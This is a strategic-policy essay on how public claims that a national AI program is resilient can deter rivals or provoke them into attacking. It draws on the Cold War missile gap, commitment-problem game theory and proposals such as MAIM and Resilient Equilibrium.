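When a government tries to show that its AI program would survive an attack, rivals also wonder why it wants them to know and what it plans to do once nobody can stop it. A claim of resilience can therefore leave a program in more danger than silence would. Rivals may expose the claim as a bluff or take it as a sign of a hidden program. They may also attack before the claim comes true, or decide that only missiles could still stop the program.

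### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, the R-7, and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a version of the same rocket. For the next four years the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed a growing lead in long-range missiles and boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out like sausages. From November 1958 he pressed Western forces to leave West Berlin, and the supposed missiles strengthened his demand.

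The R-7 was in fact huge, expensive and slow to fuel, and the Soviet Union deployed only a handful. American officials could not be sure of this. By some of their estimates, the Soviet Union would have several hundred missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. In August 1960 an American spy satellite returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The next month Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that the United States had the stronger nuclear force.

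Khrushchev's boasts gained him a few years of prestige, but they helped to justify an American buildup that left the Soviet Union further behind. Kennedy sped up missile production in 1961, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Historians disagree about how much of the buildup was due to the boasts and how much to American domestic politics. Many see Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 as partly an attempt to repair the weakness the photographs had exposed.

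A false claim of resilience would probably frighten rivals less than Khrushchev's claims did, because he claimed a power to destroy. But it could still weaken the deterrence a program already had. In the earlier example, a rival that is 60% sure a program is resilient expects an attack to delay it by 11.4 months and does not attack. Suppose the government lists five backup sites and the rival discovers that one is an empty building. If one resilient program in twenty would make such a false claim, but half of the fragile ones would, the rival's confidence falls to 13%. It then expects a delay of 21 months and attacks, even if the other four sites are real.

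A claim that was true when the government made it but is now outdated can look much like a bluff to rivals. For example, a site may have worked when officials listed it, but its spare chips may since have gone to a paying customer.

A government may not know that rivals have discovered its claims are false. President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap before the satellites flew, because U-2 photographs had shown no large missile force, but he kept the flights and the photographs secret. A rival that found an AI program's backups were empty might also keep quiet to protect its sources. The bluffing government would then keep relying on deterrence it no longer had.

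### What unseen reserves suggest

A government could claim to have hidden reserves, such as spare chips, extra sites or more copies of a model, without revealing where they are. But a rival that believed the claim would learn that the program was larger than it had thought. Rivals can be deterred without a full count of a program's sites, but they need one to judge how powerful the program is becoming.

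If compute triples every year, a program with 50% more compute than rivals had counted is more than four months further along than they thought, and one with twice as much is about seven and a half months further along. Claiming to have hidden copies of an unreleased model also confirms that the model exists and that its owner thinks it is worth hiding.

Even ordinary commercial backups may make rivals suspicious. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to keep publicizing their breakthroughs, but warn that a visible commercial industry could serve as cover for military work and breed suspicion. Patell and Guest quote research on how the Chinese military saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The research found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American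 state power. Officials who think this way could see a company's spare data centers as a government reserve, whatever the company built them for.

Distributed training makes undeclared work more plausible. If training a frontier model takes a giant campus, a rival can follow most of the important work by watching a few places. After a successful demonstration across eight ordinary sites, the rival can no longer rely on this, because any group of medium-sized data centers might be training a secret model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that better algorithms, chips and distributed training will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for going beyond today's frontier.

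They also describe how hidden work could lead to a mistaken strike. A government that thinks its opponent has started hiding its most advanced projects may wrongly conclude that a particular data center is training the most powerful system so far, and fire missiles at it. Hiding the work would then shift the danger to another site and everyone near it.

### The closing window

A true claim of resilience can invite an attack if the program will soon be resilient but isn't yet. A state that is about to become stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use its strength. The political scientist Robert Powell analysed this problem in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), and Patell and Guest cite him for the point that a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information.

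Suppose a rising country and a declining one divide 100 units of wealth in each of two years. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on and each side loses 10. The declining country has a 70% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance next year. Its choices compare as follows:

- If it fights now, it can expect 70% of 200, minus 10, which is 130.
- If it waits, the most the rising country could give it this year is 100. Next year it could demand only 10, which is what it would expect from fighting then (20% of 100, minus 10). The total is at most 110.

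So the declining country fights now. Both countries would do better with a deal that gave the declining country 70 each year. It would receive 140 in total, and the rising country would keep 60, more than the 50 it can expect from war. But the declining country knows that next year the rising country would have no reason to give it more than 10.

When a state announces that its AI program will become resilient, a rival learns that its chance to attack is running out. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 60% chance that the program will threaten it, and expects to know within a year. A month of delay is worth 1 to the rival if the program is a threat and nothing if it isn't. An open attack reduces the rival's payoff by 12, as before, and would delay the program by 24 months if carried out today. The table gives the rival's expected gain compared with never attacking.

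| Rival's choice | Program still fragile next year | Program resilient next year |
|---|---|---|
| Attack now | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Wait, then attack only if the program is a threat | 7.2 | 0 |

A rival does better to wait and see while the program stays fragile, because it can still attack later. If the government announces that its backups will be ready within the year, the rival would lose that chance by waiting, so it attacks now.

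Patell and Guest derive a similar rule for a rival that must decide before a more powerful state gains its advantage. The rival attacks if the chance that the other state will turn aggressive is greater than

cost of fighting / harm the rival would suffer

In the example, a successful attack is worth 24 against a real threat, so the limit is 12/24, or 50%. If the rival thought it had 240 to lose, a 5% chance would be enough. Rivals that believe the most dramatic forecasts about AI are therefore the most likely to react badly to news of future resilience.

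Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that entered a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. But he notes that leaders are reluctant to take large risks knowingly, and that wars between states have been rare over the past 80 years. A rival that was running out of time to act would probably attack openly only if it was already very frightened.

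The risk also depends on how quickly the new backups shorten the delay an attack would cause. If they would cut it from 24 months to 20 within the year, waiting would be worth 4.8 and the rival would wait. It would attack now only if the delay would fall below 16 months. If the government's aims are peaceful, building more slowly gives the rival time to learn that it has nothing to fear, but it also leaves the program open to attack for longer.

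### When only missiles are left

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM relies mainly on sabotage and cyberattacks, which may not always be available. Governments and companies will probably guard the largest projects more heavily, use many AI systems to find and fix software flaws, and monitor staff more closely. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, a rival could uphold MAIM only by threatening missile strikes, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call "a dangerously unstable situation". A state with weaker cyber forces could run out of milder options sooner than others.

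These options may already be less useful than the theory assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that cyberattacks have rarely had a large impact, even in wars between states with leading cyber forces.

Protecting a program against sabotage can make a strike more likely if the program is still vulnerable to one. Suppose each month of delay is worth 1 point to a rival. Covert sabotage would delay a fragile program by 14 months and set the rival back 1 point, for a net gain of 13. An open strike would delay it by 24 months and set the rival back 12, for a net gain of 12, so the rival prefers sabotage. If the government makes sabotage useless but leaves its frontier work at two or three sites, a strike becomes the rival's best choice. If the program could also recover from a strike in 3 months, a strike would leave the rival 9 points worse off, so it would do neither.

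The danger therefore comes from uneven resilience, when a program is well protected against intruders but still concentrated in a few buildings. Ordinary security advice encourages this, because fewer sites and copies are easier to guard. A government worried about missiles would do better to develop backup sites before its defenses against intruders, or at the same time.

Since the harm from a real strike on a nuclear power would far exceed 12, a rival that could no longer use sabotage might have to accept the program or negotiate. Sabotage also carries a risk of war. Mueller warns that a small war can grow out of something even smaller, and advises governments against clandestine attacks on a serious adversary unless they are ready for exposure and escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think both MAIM and an unrestrained race would raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but they can't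 tell which would raise it more.

### Vulnerable on purpose, or resilient on purpose?

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI sites left open to attack because they fear what the owner of an unstoppable program might do. The United States and the Soviet Union acted on a similar fear when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. They limited their missile defenses because a country with good enough defenses might strike first without fearing retaliation. If a resilient AI program is like those defenses, rivals have good reason to dislike it.

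Mazarr's proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, treats resilience as more like a missile submarine, which calms both sides because neither can hope to destroy the other's. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* he argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Peace in the Cold War rested on neither side being able to disarm the other, whereas MAIM relies on each side being constantly ready to attack. He proposes four measures:

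- formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress, along with public assurances and openness about policy
- better intelligence about AI programs and about dangerous uses of AI
- enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind
- resilience across society, including dispersed and hardened AI infrastructure, stronger cybersecurity and disaster recovery

He centers this strategy on resilience, whereas MAIM centers on the threat of attack. His case depends on progress being gradual, as he expects, with many advances taking years to turn into real power, so that no single moment gives one country mastery over another. He admits that beliefs matter at least as much as facts, and that a sudden threshold could change how leaders think. He thinks neither American nor Chinese officials currently expect one.

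Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. Their AGI Rideout strategy would make the American AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. It aims to keep American options open rather than to win the race or slow it down. The countermeasures may be harder than the backups to present as harmless, since rivals could see them as weapons programs.

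An anonymous blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), objects that the strategy assumes Chinese leaders share RAND's idea of stability, when they might instead see protected infrastructure as preparation for a technological monopoly or for war. The post offers no evidence of how Chinese officials see such infrastructure. Its stronger objection is that a nuclear arsenal that survives an attack is about as powerful as before, but an AI program that can improve itself may survive and keep pulling ahead.

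The dispute therefore depends largely on how fast AI could give one country a decisive lead. If progress is gradual and both sides are resilient, each government has less to gain from attacking and little reason to fear the other's program. If a short lead could become permanent, a resilient leader would frighten the countries behind it, whose own resilience would mainly protect their chance to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to think a decisive lead would be hard to get. It might require AI many generations ahead of everyone else's, and well-equipped states can probably steal models from today's companies.

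Mueller writes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure", so it has to choose where they conflict. But he thinks they conflict less often than this suggests. Most measures that protect an AI program add little offensive military power, and many pose little or no threat to anyone.

He also doubts that deliberate vulnerability would reassure rivals much, because it works only if they believe they could punish misbehavior severely enough to prevent it. Nuclear weapons may be a special case, because a few warheads can do enormous damage and physics makes them hard to stop. Nobody knows whether the threat of losing data centers would restrain a country about to gain an overwhelming advantage.

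Mueller is right that a spare data center is harmless in itself. But a rival that expects AI to bring dominance will worry about the work the data center keeps going, so how resilience looks to that rival also depends on what the state says about its aims.

### Wording, timing and restraint

The safest claim describes something the program has already done. A rival can check a claim such as "We lost a third of our capacity in a planned shutdown and resumed training within two days," whereas "Nobody can stop our program" is harder to prove and suggests that the government wants to be unstoppable. If the government dated its claims and promptly corrected any that became outdated, rivals would be less likely to mistake an honest error for a bluff.

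Officials should also avoid hinting at hidden reserves. If a government publishes how its compute is divided among its largest sites, it can state that the total includes spare capacity. A government that must keep some sites secret could base its public case for resilience only on the sites that rivals can see.

A claim of resilience alarms rivals more when officials or companies also promise permanent dominance through AI. Mueller advises a leading state with an insecure rival not to oversell AGI's military and coercive potential. He adds that the American government has little control over this message, because companies and individuals have strong incentives to make dramatic predictions that attract investment.

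Announcing backups only once they work gives rivals no deadline for acting first, although satellites will still show large construction projects. Regular reports in quiet times are also less alarming than a sudden announcement in a crisis, which rivals may take as a sign that the government is preparing to act.

Restraint could do more than careful wording, because it addresses why rivals care about the program. In the closing-window example, the rival attacks because it sees a 60% chance that the program will threaten it. If reassurance cut that chance to 45%, the rival would lose 1.2 by attacking now, so it would hold back even though the program was about to become resilient. A rival that thought it had 240 to lose would hold back only if reassurance brought the chance below 5%.

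Patell and Guest think that modest reassurance may often be enough, because rivals are unlikely to be certain that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States will be the country to gain it, or that Washington would use it to destroy them. The reassurance may also need to last only until the strategic situation changes. Among other things, they suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. As a precedent, they point out that the United States at times during the Cold War designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win a nuclear war.

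Mazarr proposes promising not to attack other countries' AI programs, which would fit well with a claim of resilience. A government that protects its own program while keeping the option of sabotaging its rivals' would seem to want safety only for itself. Mueller also recommends that the United States and China discuss shared AI risks and mutually beneficial uses, to make the status quo a little more acceptable to both.

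American export controls on advanced chips limit the hardware China could use for backup sites, so Chinese leaders may doubt Washington when it says it wants both programs to be resilient. Relaxing the controls would make that message more convincing, but China could also use the chips to catch up, which the controls are meant to prevent.
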